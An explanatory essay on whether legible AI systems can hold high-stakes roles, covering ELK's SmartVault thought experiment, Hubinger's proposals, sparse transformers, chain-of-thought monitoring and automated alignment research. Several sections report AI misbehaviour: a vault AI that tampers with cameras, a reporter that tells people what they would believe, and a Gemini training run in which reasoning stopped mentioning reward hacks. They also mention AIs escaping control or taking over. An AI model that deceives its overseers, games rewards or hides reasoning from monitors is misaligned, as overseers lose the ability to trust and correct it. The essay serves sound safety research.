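# Reserving legible AI systems for high-stakes roles: can they compete there, and can they stay?

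## What is the proposal to reserve legible AI for high-stakes roles?

A legible AI system is one whose world model, reasoning or output people can follow and check. Most powerful AI systems fall well short of this. They are neural networks, programs with millions or billions of numerical settings that a training procedure gradually adjusts until the program does well on its examples. Engineers write the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules that the finished network applies, and nobody can simply read them off afterwards. This is usually called the black box problem: people see what goes in and what comes out, but what happens in between is a mystery (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). An opaque system is one that its developers built for performance, without requiring that people can follow how it works.

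"Legible" can describe a system's world model, its reasoning or its output, and a system can have one kind of legibility without the others. A world model is a system's internal representation of how things are and what will follow from an action. It is legible if an engineer can find, say, the part that tracks whether a valve is open. Reasoning is legible if a person can follow the steps from the question to the decision. Output is legible if people can check it no matter what produced it, as they can with a mathematical proof.

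Meeting any of these requirements usually takes extra money, computing power or time, or makes the system less capable. AI safety researchers call what developers give up to make a capable system safe an "alignment tax". One proposal is to reserve legible systems for high-stakes roles, meaning jobs in which one undetected error or betrayal could do severe or irreversible harm, and to allow opaque systems in all others.

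### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, illustrates the case for wanting a legible world model with a thought experiment. A building called the SmartVault holds a diamond. It has so many sensors and moving parts that its owner cannot operate it, so an AI does. The AI is built around a predictor, which takes footage from a camera in the vault and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would record next if the vault carried out those actions. Another model, trained on people's verdicts, scores how good the predicted footage looks. A search procedure scores many action sequences this way and runs the one with the best score.

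If the sequence of actions is short (shut the door when someone runs for it), the owner can follow the whole plan. If it is long, the owner can still see a diamond on its pedestal in the predicted footage. But the score depends only on that footage, so a sequence that ends with a fake on the pedestal, or with a picture of the diamond stuck in front of the lens, gets the same score as one that stops the thief.

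Christiano and colleagues are unwilling to rely on more cameras or more attentive guards, though both would help. A sophisticated enough planner may get around any given set of sensors, and an owner who must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is already in a bad position.

They would rather question the predictor. If it correctly forecasts what a tampered camera will show, its calculations must represent the tampering somewhere. So they imagine attaching a "reporter", an extra component that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room, and training it on easy cases where people know the right answer. A reporter that translates the predictor's internal state into human terms would pass this training, but so would one that reports what a person watching the footage would believe. Because the two give the same answers on easy cases, the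 training examples don't favour the first over the second. But if a theft is too clever for any human observer to detect, perhaps because it exploits some fact about transistors that no human knows, the second reporter will answer that the diamond is safe.

The honest reporter would be easier to pick out if the predictor used human concepts, but it may not. A person keeps track of where the diamond is, whereas the predictor might have no entry for "diamond" and only record what occupies each point in space. That mismatch is mild, since a short program could find the diamond by checking each point. A predictor might also forecast events from regularities in how groups behave, without representing what any individual believes or wants. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a messier case, in which the predictor's internal workings do not correspond to any concept a person would recognise.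 They call the general problem ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things a person or system uses to describe the world.

People could try to learn the predictor's concepts, with other AI systems as tutors. The report replies that a legible world model may well cost far more to train. Its example is a network that predicts how a protein will fold and can also break down and explain why, compared with one that only predicts the fold. The authors offer this argument only as a plausible case, without measurements.

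Another, much blunter remedy is to build only systems whose plans people can follow. Christiano and colleagues give it one paragraph. They worry about a world in which choosing incomprehensible plans by their predicted consequences "turns out to be a very effective strategy". Someone in that world would have a strong incentive to build a system that does this, and might deploy it despite the risk and everyone else's efforts. In a footnote, they also set aside the related hope that people could get by with narrow, well-scoped models and never train one with an incomprehensible picture of the whole world. They do so because they have chosen to study the worst case and want to remove the economic incentive for taking the risk.

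The report's objection to the blunt remedy holds only if incomprehensible planning is much more effective and nobody can stop those who would use it. The report also doesn't offer a finished alternative. Christiano himself estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to the reporter problem exists, so a fallback may be needed.

### Competitive at what?

Christiano and colleagues call a solution competitive if it takes only a little more computation than training the unsafe system would. A legible system that took ten times as much computation would fail that test, whatever its job.

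Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, uses a looser standard with two parts. A training method is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing that lead. A system is performance-competitive if it can do the jobs for which people want advanced AI. A legible vault controller that guards as well as any other but takes three extra years to train has a problem only with training competitiveness. One that is easy to train but cannot handle a plan of more than ten steps has a problem only with performance competitiveness. On these definitions, whether a tenfold cost matters depends on how far ahead the developer is and what the system is for.

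Hubinger asks for competitiveness because safety alone is too easy to get. Doing nothing is also safe, and it leaves the world exactly as dangerous as it was. A safe system has to reduce the risk from everybody else's systems too, and he names three ways in which it could:

- It could serve as a model of how to build safe advanced AI.
- It could be powerful enough to help with later alignment research, which is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend.
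- It could give its owners a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival can resist them, which they could then use to reduce the risk by other means.

None of these requires winning the general market. A demonstration has to work and be affordable for other developers to copy, but it doesn't need customers in advertising or online shopping. A system that helps to align its successors has to be good at that research but can be useless at everything else. A handicapped system is poorly suited to gaining a decisive advantage, which requires enormous power, though power in one field might be enough. Hubinger suggests that an AI confined to scientific and technical problems could bring its owners large enough gains to invest heavily in aligning other kinds of AI.

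His verdicts on particular designs also depend on the job. In what he calls microscope AI, developers train a predictor, check that it is not itself searching for ways to achieve some goal, and then study what it has learned. People use that knowledge to make the decisions, so the approach depends on their being able to understand the predictor's model of the world. Hubinger thinks it has a good chance of being enough where an organisation makes a small number of weighty decisions, such as running a company or directing AI research, because keeping a person in the loop adds little burden there. It would not work for controlling a robot's hand, or for small decisions so numerous that nobody could afford to hire people to make them.

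STEM AI, Hubinger's term for an AI confined to science, engineering and mathematics, shows the risk of choosing roles by their importance. It might cure major diseases, and by that measure it competes very well. But its safety comes from never modelling humans, so it cannot help with alignment research, which is about what humans want. Hubinger fears that it could make powerful AI much easier to build without making that AI any more likely to be aligned. The world could then be in more danger than before, even if STEM AI succeeded completely in its own field.

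### Black boxes for low stakes

Logan Riggs Smith makes the proposal most directly in a forum post, *Black boxes for low stakes, interpretable AI for high stakes*. Smith works on interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. He points out that black boxes don't have to take over every job. He suggests that general black boxes could do low-stakes work, such as verifiable mathematical proofs and some code, while narrow, robust models could do high-stakes work in banks, the electric grid and medicine. He calls a model interpretable if engineers can cleanly debug it and make strong claims that it is robust. In the terms used above, such a system has a legible world model and legible reasoning.

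His case is mainly commercial. He thinks such models would still support an industry worth billions of dollars if they were ten times less efficient than ordinary ones but completely interpretable. A company would gladly train a model of human biology for ten times as long if the model could reveal the markers of dementia and so give the company something to sell. Models for a single task are also small. Riggs Smith puts typical medical-imaging networks at 10 to 150 million parameters (the adjustable settings), a tiny fraction of the size of a leading language model, so training them would often be inexpensive even at ten times the usual cost. The large AI companies need not lose out, since they could train a big opaque network and then distil particular tasks from it into interpretable models. He also expects that once someone has shown that the safer product exists, regulators will have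 something definite to require.

His low-stakes examples differ in important ways. A verifiable proof is low-stakes because its output is legible, so if the proof is wrong, the check fails and little harm follows. The same opaque system would be much more worrying if it gave advice that nobody could check. Code is harder to classify, and probably only some of it is low-stakes, since a program that is harmless on a laptop may end up running a substation.

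Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made an older form of this proposal. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI’s Black Boxes*, she has spent much of her career pressing her field to replace black boxes with models that are transparent and still accurate. She has argued in an editorial in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that people should abandon black boxes for high-stakes decisions. As IAPA's *Stop Gambling with Black Box and Explainable Models on High-Stakes Decisions* recounts, she also rejects the common compromise of adding a further model to explain the black box, and wants decision-makers to use a transparent model in the first place. Riggs Smith gives similar advice, but Rudin's case rests on transparent models being just as accurate, which would make choosing them simply good practice, while Riggs Smith allows that they may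 have a serious handicap and argues that some buyers would accept it.

There is some reason to think such buyers exist. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has written that opacity keeps AI systems out of many applications, including high-stakes finance. Where that is true, a legible system would compete with human staff and older software, not with opaque AI. This advantage would last only while buyers refuse opaque systems, and a bank that sees its rivals profit from them may soon start using them too.

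The larger difficulty, as Riggs Smith acknowledges, is that the product does not exist yet. He works on tensor networks, which are neural networks built so that the tools of linear algebra apply to the whole of them, and he gives this line of research a 40% chance of solving interpretability in full. Building networks this way sacrifices only a modest amount of performance, but he is stuck on understanding them. In a companion post, *If you're interpreting less than 1B parameter models*, he reports that he cannot yet interpret even one the size of the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and so cannot present such networks as a safe alternative. The tenfold figure is therefore a supposition about what buyers would put up with. Nobody has measured the cost of complete interpretability, because nobody has achieved it.

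Riggs Smith lists only banks, the grid and medicine as high-stakes settings. Writers on AI safety also have other jobs in mind. Christiano and colleagues describe a hope, common among people who are optimistic about alignment, that developers can get by with training only weaker AI systems on tasks that break down into pieces humans can understand. Those systems would then help reach a more stable situation, for instance by solving alignment. Several of Hubinger's 11 proposals depend on a person overseeing a new model by inspecting it with help from an earlier one, and it would be odd to trust the earlier model with this if people could not understand it. With these additions, the reserved roles are alignment research, critical infrastructure, oversight of other AI systems, and decisions, such as medical ones, where a single error can do grave harm.

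### Three claims and three kinds of role

Put this way, the proposal makes three claims, and it fails if any one of them is false:

1. Legible systems can do the reserved jobs well enough, in spite of the cost of legibility.
2. Opaque systems will not displace them from those jobs. An operator might displace a legible system openly, by buying a different product, or gradually, by relying more and more on an opaque system's advice until the legible one is a formality.
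3. Holding those jobs is enough to keep the whole situation safe while opaque systems do everything else.

Riggs Smith argues for the first two, chiefly on commercial grounds. He writes very little about whether the reserved jobs are enough, which is natural in an argument about markets but leaves a large gap in an argument about safety. The SmartVault objection applies both to whether legible systems can keep the reserved jobs and to whether those jobs are enough. Someone who deploys an incomprehensible planner because it works so well may deploy it in the bank or the control room, displacing the legible system, or somewhere outside the reserved roles. Christiano and colleagues imagine AI systems building a factory in Tanzania so complicated that no human can tell whether it is making tiny drones that will try to kill everyone. A list of high-stakes roles drawn up in advance would probably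 leave out such a factory, because it would seem like ordinary business until somebody knew what it made.

The performance lost to legibility also matters more in some jobs than in others. None of these authors sorts jobs by how much extra performance is worth, so the division below is only a working one, used to keep unlike cases separate.

In a fixed-standard role, performance above a set level adds little. A lift controller, for example, has to stop the lift level with the floor and never open the doors onto an empty shaft. Once it does this reliably, a cleverer controller is hardly worth having. A legible system that meets the standard can stay in such a role for decades, and its main disadvantage is that it costs more.

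In an open-ended role, every gain in performance has value. In diagnosis, for example, a doctor who catches one more cancer in every thousand patients is a better doctor, however good they already were. A legible system's handicap in this role is the cancers it misses that a more accurate opaque system would catch. There is therefore always a reason to switch to the opaque system, and it may well be a humane one.

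In a contested role, success depends on matching an opponent or a rival. A spam filter that worked well last year can fail this year, even if it is unchanged, because spammers have found new tricks. A legible system in such a role has to keep up with whatever the other side uses, which need not be legible.

One institution can contain all three. A hospital runs lifts, reads scans and defends its records against ransomware, and a legible system might be a good choice for running the lifts but a poor one for protecting the records. The SmartVault is in the same category as the spam filter. Its owner wanted an AI because robbery attempts can be very sophisticated, and a vault that carries out only the plans its owner can follow will work best against thieves who are limited in the same way.

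## How much does legibility cost, and does a narrow role reduce the cost?

Riggs Smith's tenfold handicap is a guess, but researchers have measured the handicap for partly legible systems. It ranges from nothing to a thousandfold increase in computing power, depending mainly on what people want to be able to read. Legibility may add no handicap to a scorecard that predicts whether a borrower will repay. Tracing the steps inside even a small language model takes an extremely large amount of computing power. Models that write out their reasoning in English are still fairly easy to read, though developers may give up that legibility for better performance.

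### Tracing a network's inner workings

The most demanding kind of legibility is being able to trace how a network gets from its input to its output, which would make both its world model and its reasoning legible. Ordinary networks are dense, meaning that nearly every neuron (a unit that computes one number) feeds into nearly every neuron in the next layer. A concept is spread across many neurons, each of which usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts too.

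In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried to prevent this tangle by allowing very few connections. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on Python code. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength, and a weight of zero means no connection. After every training update, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and tightened the limit gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

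They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, or "circuit", that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

Some circuits were small enough to explain completely. A Python string that opens with a single quotation mark has to close with one, and the circuit that handles this has 12 components and nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark and another records its type. An attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, then carries the type forward to where the string ends.

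Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers predict a mistake. A different circuit computes how deeply one list is nested inside another by averaging over all the text so far. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close its brackets wrongly, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Anyone running a high-stakes system would want that kind of warning.

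Gao and colleagues' legible, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both in training and in use. The researchers think they can reduce this somewhat, for instance by keeping neurons from going dead during training and by using better software for sparse calculations. But AI chips get their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and most of that work is wasted on a sparse network, whose blocks are full of scattered zeros. Nvidia's H100 chip does roughly 989 trillion operations a second on its block-multiplying units and only about 60 trillion on everything else. Even a chip designed for sparse networks would need extra space for wiring, so the researchers expect that sparse networks will never be as efficient as dense ones. They think such models are unlikely ever to be as capable as the best systems.

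If leading developers quadruple their training compute every year, a legible model with the same budget and a hundredfold handicap would be more than three years behind, and one with a thousandfold handicap would be five years behind. Leads among the top developers are closer to months, so the method clearly fails Hubinger's test of training competitiveness for a general-purpose model.

Explaining a legible model also takes labour. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and explained each by hand in about a researcher-day. At that rate, one person would need about 40 working years to explain 10,000 behaviours. AI systems could take over much of this work, and the team hopes that sparse circuits will make that easier. They also admit that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case more labour would not help.

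Riggs Smith's own figure for tensor-transformers, the transformer version of his tensor networks, is far lower. He estimates that they take 15% more wall-clock (elapsed) time in the worst case. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because sparse transformers have already yielded circuits that people can explain, on toy tasks, while tensor-transformers may turn out to be easier to understand but are still not fully interpretable. He expects that adding constraints to make them so could reduce their efficiency.

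### Reading the reasoning as text

Many language models now write out a "chain of thought" before they answer. This makes some of their reasoning legible even though nobody understands the network that produces it. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that a network can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass, so on a hard problem it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back in as input for the next step. Developers wanted the better answers, and they had to give up almost nothing extra to get the readable text as well.

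A text can be easy to read and still leave out what matters, so Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, measure two properties. Legibility, in their narrower sense, is whether a person can follow the text. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. They used a language model to grade the chains of thought of several frontier models on hard problems, and the models scored well on both. They caution that these scores are little evidence about a model that is deliberately trying to evade its readers.

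OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) comes closest to measuring what developers give up for legibility. It defines monitorability as how well an observer can predict something about a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. The researchers tested this with 13 evaluations. In one type, they changed the model's surroundings, for example by adding a hint, and checked whether an observer could tell from the reasoning that the change had affected the answer. In almost every setting, observers who could read the chain of thought did much better than those who saw only actions and answers.

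OpenAI trained models spanning a hundredfold range of initial training compute and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A small model that reasoned at length could often match a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. A plausible reason is that a larger network can do more thinking internally for each word it writes. Choosing the small model requires more computation at the time of use and sacrifices a little capability. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a "monitorability tax".

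These results are encouraging, but OpenAI trained each model only once and tested its ability only in maths, science and coding, the subjects it was trained on. OpenAI also left out the delay from longer reasoning, which could matter more than the computing bill in a control room. And the exchange works only where the large model is not already reasoning at high effort. If a role needs the largest model at its greatest effort, no smaller model can match it.

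OpenAI also tried asking models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy", and giving the observer the reasoning behind the replies. In preliminary experiments, this improved monitorability. The method suits a high-stakes role fairly well, because an operator could ask the extra questions only when a decision looked suspicious.

To keep a model's reasoning readable, developers also have to avoid penalising the model for what it writes there. Such a penalty is tempting when a model writes that it is about to reward hack, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

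*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, the model used hacking-related language 61% less often, while features of its solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that its reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google stopped showing the reasoning to the grader, hacking-related language stayed roughly constant, which suggests that penalties from a grader that could see the reasoning led the model to mention hacking less.

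The reasoning may have been as easy to read as before, but it left more out. Nearly two-thirds of the hacks still appeared in it at the end, so a monitor would have been of some use. The run was also small and not part of any production model, and the figures could be quite different in a larger one. Still, a developer who wants informative reasoning probably has to leave it alone and correct bad behaviour by other means.

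A larger threat is that models may stop doing their reasoning in text. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique in OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model had improved its performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. The technique is recurrent depth, in which a model passes its internal results through the same layers several times before it writes the next word. More of the reasoning then takes place in vectors, which are long lists of numbers that people cannot read. "Neuralese" is the nickname for this. According to Hashim, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that the news, if true, might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the company was committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable, as reported by Kahn (2026), in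 *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*

An unnamed developer, quoted by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 in *突发：OpenAI Astra模型被曝安全风险* (2026), roughly estimates that a recurrent-depth model with 10 trillion parameters would match an ordinary one with 13.8 trillion. A rival that refused to use recurrent depth and kept its model's reasoning in text would then need a model 38% larger. This is one outsider's guess, and it counts only parameters, leaving out the computation needed for each extra pass through the layers. If it is close to right, keeping reasoning readable is still a much smaller sacrifice than using a sparse network, by a factor of hundreds. But the gap between recurrent-depth and ordinary models could widen as developers improve the technique, and a hospital or grid operator can only buy a model with readable reasoning if somebody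 still trains one.

### Simple models for tables of data

Rudin's claim that transparent models are often as accurate as opaque ones rests mostly on tabular data, where each row is a case and each column is something meaningful, such as a person's age or number of late payments.

Rudin's best-known example is a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO. FICO gave teams data on people who had applied to borrow against their homes, and asked them to train a black box to predict who would fail to repay, then explain it. Rudin's team at Duke submitted a transparent model instead. It sorts the variables into a few groups, scores each group and combines the scores into an estimate of risk, so a rejected applicant can see which part of their history counted against them. The team found it about as accurate as the black boxes they trained on the same data, and FICO gave them an award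 for it.

The seizure-risk score 2HELPS2B, which Rudin helped to develop, is simpler still. Doctors use it to decide which hospital patients need longer monitoring with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. An algorithm chose six features, five from the recording and one from the patient's history, and gave each one or two points. The chance of a seizure is about 5% for a patient with no points and above 95% for one with six or more. A doctor can add up the points without a computer, and the score's name is a mnemonic for what to count.

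Rudin has a general explanation for results like these. When data are noisy, many different models usually fit them about equally well, and if there are enough such models, at least one is likely to be simple. This seems right for credit records and medical charts, but it depends on the input variables already capturing most of the relevant information. For example, someone has to read the EEG and recognise the telltale patterns before 2HELPS2B can add up a score.

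Work with images and language consists mostly of recognising patterns. A radiologist can learn nothing from a single pixel, and a network becomes accurate by building its own features from millions of them. Rudin's group has tried to make image classifiers legible by having them support each classification with similar patches from the training images, and has reported little loss of accuracy. People can follow the comparison, but the part of the network that decides which patches are similar is still opaque. No existing points table can write software or find a flaw in a safety argument.

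### What a narrow role saves

Legibility may be tolerable even if it greatly increases the computation a role needs, as long as only a few roles require it. Suppose the reserved roles account for a share *s* of all the computation that AI systems use, and legibility multiplies the computation those roles need by *k*. The other roles still use 1 − *s*, and the reserved roles now use *ks*, so the total rises from 1 to 1 + *s*(*k* − 1).

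| Share of compute in reserved roles (*s*) | Cost multiplier (*k*) | Rise in total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 900% |
| 1% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | about 10% |

If legibility multiplied costs by ten, making 1% of AI systems legible would add only 9% to the total cost, while making all of them legible would be ruinous. At the top of the range for sparse transformers, where the multiplier is about 1,000, reserving legible systems for roles that use even a thousandth of all compute would roughly double the total. Keeping the increase near 10% would limit those roles to about one ten-thousandth of compute.

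The formula also spreads the cost over everyone, but a hospital's own bill can rise tenfold while the total rises 9%. Sharing the cost would require a subsidy, a tax or a large company willing to absorb it for its own reasons. Otherwise the operators of the most sensitive systems pay all of it.

Not every reserved role will use a small share of the total computation. An overseer that does one unit of computation for every 20 units of work it checks would account for about 4.8% of the total. If making it legible multiplied its computation by a hundred, the total would rise by about 471%. If it checked only one piece of work in every hundred, the rise would be about 5%, but the other 99 would go unchecked.

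The formula is most misleading about training, where a role saves money by needing less ability, not by being used less often. All the users of a general-purpose model share the cost of training it, whereas the few users of a separate legible model have to pay for all of its training. Suppose the general model takes 100 units of computation to train and a reserved role makes up 0.1% of its use. The role's share of the training is 0.1 units, and a hundredfold handicap would seem to raise that to 10. But the role needs a whole model, and a legible one with the same general ability would take 10,000 units. To bring that down to 10, the role would have to need so little ability that an opaque model for it would take only a thousandth as much training as the general one.

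### Are task-specific models small enough?

In medical imaging, at least, Riggs Smith is right that a large handicap would be affordable. ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network with about 25 million parameters, takes several hours to train on one modern AI chip. With a thousandfold handicap, it would take several thousand chip-hours. At a few dollars an hour, that is perhaps tens of thousands of dollars, a small sum for a company that sells medical equipment. In use, a scan that took a few milliseconds to analyse would take a few seconds, which hardly matters to a radiologist. The same delay would be too long for a device that has to disconnect a faulty power line within a fraction of a second.

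A network that is cheap to train may still be too large to understand. Gao and colleagues report that they still struggle to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and typical imaging networks can be larger than that. The smallest GPT-2, which is still too large for Riggs Smith to explain, has about 124 million parameters. Counts from such different designs are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that many imaging networks are at or beyond the limit of what anyone can explain. A company could therefore easily afford the extra cost of a legible network and still find none to buy.

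Other reserved jobs sound narrow but are broad. An assistant for alignment research has to read papers, write code and follow arguments about systems that nobody has built yet. Defending a power company's network requires understanding whatever software the attacker exploits. These jobs seem to need much of the knowledge in a general model, so a small model probably could not do them.

Gao and colleagues suggest explaining only one important kind of behaviour in a large dense model, such as deception, by building a sparse counterpart for it. This would take far fewer resources than explaining the whole model, and the dense model would keep its abilities, but the rest of it would stay opaque. They have trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with "bridges" that translate between the internal states of the two. The tests so far use four-layer models and involve choosing punctuation.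 In one, they edited the part of a sparse model that records the type of quotation mark and carried the change across the bridge. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.

These calculations assume that a legible system can do the job if enough money is spent on it. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues could improve both capability and interpretability by making a network larger while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed, so spending more can improve legibility to some extent. But if the method stops working above a certain level of capability, more spending will not help. That limit would matter least in fixed-standard roles, where the capability required could be far below it.

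## Could legible systems do the alignment research that matters?

The proposal to reserve roles for legible systems is strongest for alignment research, because that work might eventually be finished. A power grid needs a controller for as long as it runs, so a legible controller would have to compete with opaque ones indefinitely. But if legible systems worked out how to make capable general systems safe, developers could build those systems and retire the legible ones, whose disadvantage would then no longer matter. A disadvantage that would push legible systems out of a role over fifty years may be tolerable for five.

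It needs three premises:

1. Legible systems are good enough at research to make real progress on alignment.
2. Their results make capable general systems safe at low cost.
3. The results arrive before opaque systems do irreversible harm.

The words "at low cost" matter. If the legible systems' research showed that the only safe general system is a legible one, at ten times the price, developers would be as tempted as before to use opaque systems, and the legible systems could never be retired. Speed matters too, because a legible system that would take thirty years to solve alignment is useless if people lose control of opaque systems in ten.

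### Microscope AI and STEM AI

Two of the designs that Hubinger assessed in 2020 show how a safety restriction can affect a system's suitability for this job. In microscope AI, developers train a predictor, study what it has learned and leave the decisions to people. Hubinger takes the idea from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, who compares it to using a telescope, which teaches people a little about the telescope and a great deal about the stars. In alignment research, people might train the predictor on records of thousands of training runs and learn from it an early sign of deception that no researcher had noticed.

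Hubinger argues that microscope AI could compete at directing AI research mainly because that job involves few decisions. He adds that customers might even pay extra for a human decision-maker, because other people find a human easier to negotiate with. Training the predictor should be affordable, since ordinary language models are already predictors. He is less sure how much work it would take to read out what the predictor has learned, and the work on sparse transformers gives some reason to worry, since a researcher needed about a day to explain one simple circuit.

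The design is also safe only if the predictor does not itself search for ways to achieve goals. A good enough world model can answer questions such as "what is the best action for this agent in this situation?", but Hubinger suspects that answering them involves some kind of search. Alignment researchers would probably ask such questions constantly, because they want to know what a capable agent would do. Developers might have to rule out some of the most useful questions to keep the predictor safe.

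STEM AI's safety depends on it having no model of people, because a system without one would struggle to deceive them. Its developers would use interpretability tools to check that it stays within its technical subjects, but it could still build another system that models people. Restricting it to technical subjects also makes it the only one of Hubinger's 11 designs that cannot do alignment work. It might help indirectly by speeding up whole-brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer, but he is unsure how much that would achieve.

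A restriction that makes a system safe can therefore also make it unsuitable for the role. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a milder form of this conflict in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025). He points out that alignment research requires thinking about human psychology, game theory and computer security, all of which would help an AI that wanted to escape control. He would accept the extra risk, partly because models trained on internet text have already been exposed to these subjects.

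Legibility restricts how a system works but not which subjects it can think about. It could still make a system unsuitable for alignment research if the work requires more ability than any legible system can have.

### How good does the researcher have to be?

People may be unable to solve the whole alignment problem themselves, so *Alignment MVP* (Leike, 2022) proposes a less ambitious goal, a "minimal viable product" that is aligned enough to speed up research on aligning more capable AI systems. Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, argued that this system would have to be better than the AI of 2022 but would not need to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work much faster and try many things at once. People could ask it for a hundred ideas, or a million, and keep the best.

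This relies on ideas being easier to judge than to come up with, which Leike finds true of his own work. If people cannot recognise a good alignment proposal even with AI help, he says, they will not adopt good proposals from human researchers either. The system could also be useful despite serious limitations. It would not need access to the open internet, and it could withhold some of what it knows as long as it was sometimes helpful.

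In 2023 this became an official plan. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the new OpenAI team that Leike led with Ilya Sutskever. Within four years, the team aimed to build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem.

Leike asks for a sufficiently aligned system, which need not be legible. But his argument helps the case for legible systems, because it makes alignment research closer to a fixed-standard role than an open-ended one. If the standard is the performance of a top human expert, a legible system that met it would be useful even if opaque systems were far more capable.

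Carlsmith sets the same standard. He argues that building such a researcher is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), since an aligned superintelligence would qualify. He also expects any AI capable of escaping human control to be capable of expert alignment research. If so, somebody will probably have a capable enough AI before humans lose control, and the difficulty will be getting it to do the research honestly.

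In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, one commenter suggests that a million fast-thinking AIs with Stalin's talents might be better at taking power than at alignment research. The research AIs would also be subject to an alignment tax that AIs attempting a takeover would avoid. This objection applies directly to legible systems, because making a system legible imposes such a tax. Carlsmith concedes that rogue AIs would have this advantage, though they would still have to escape first.

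No system with a legible world model comes close to meeting Leike's standard. People can explain some sparse transformers, but those models do simple tasks like closing quotation marks and brackets. The nearest candidates are large language models that write out their reasoning, which have already done some alignment research.

### Research that people can check

In a 2026 experiment, Anthropic gave Claude, its language model, a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model acts as teacher to a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

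(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's full potential − teacher's score)

A result of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reaches its full ability. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of work on four promising methods. A team of Claude agents then reached 0.97 in five more days. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

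The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that nine copies of Claude proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. The experiment used small models, the larger of which had about 4 billion parameters, and the improvement did not carry over to a production model. That is a problem for the second premise, which requires results that work on the systems people use.

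A later project's results transferred better, though on a modest scale. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents try to fix ten known faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to talk a model out of its safety rules. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on one chip, and tried to improve the model's scores on public safety tests. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help.

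The extra cost of a legible system would be affordable in work like this. If legibility had made the whole $18,000 experiment a hundred times more expensive, it would have cost $1.8 million, and the actual figure would be lower because training the test models would have cost the same. But a legible system seems to have little to add here. Claude's network is opaque, yet people could trust a good deal of what it found because they could measure the results. Chen and colleagues chose their ten faults partly because the results could be measured, and contrast them with problems such as eliciting latent knowledge, the SmartVault problem, where no public test gives the answer.

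### Research that people can only argue about

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. What he calls "number go up" research has a clear score to improve. In normal science, people have to interpret experiments and choose new ones, but they can keep testing their interpretations. Much alignment research is normal science in this sense, and he is fairly optimistic about automating it because people have a good record of judging physics and biology. In conceptual research, people can only think and argue, without results that settle the question. His examples include early proposals for overseeing AI systems, accounts of how AI could become dangerous, and the overall argument that a particular system is safe.

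Research can introduce a new concept without being conceptual in this sense. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but people could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

Carlsmith hopes that building a first automated researcher will take mostly empirical work. That researcher could then run huge numbers of experiments on ways of judging AI output, including conceptual output. If so, opaque systems could do the early, testable work under human checking, and legible systems could be reserved for the later work, where that checking fails.

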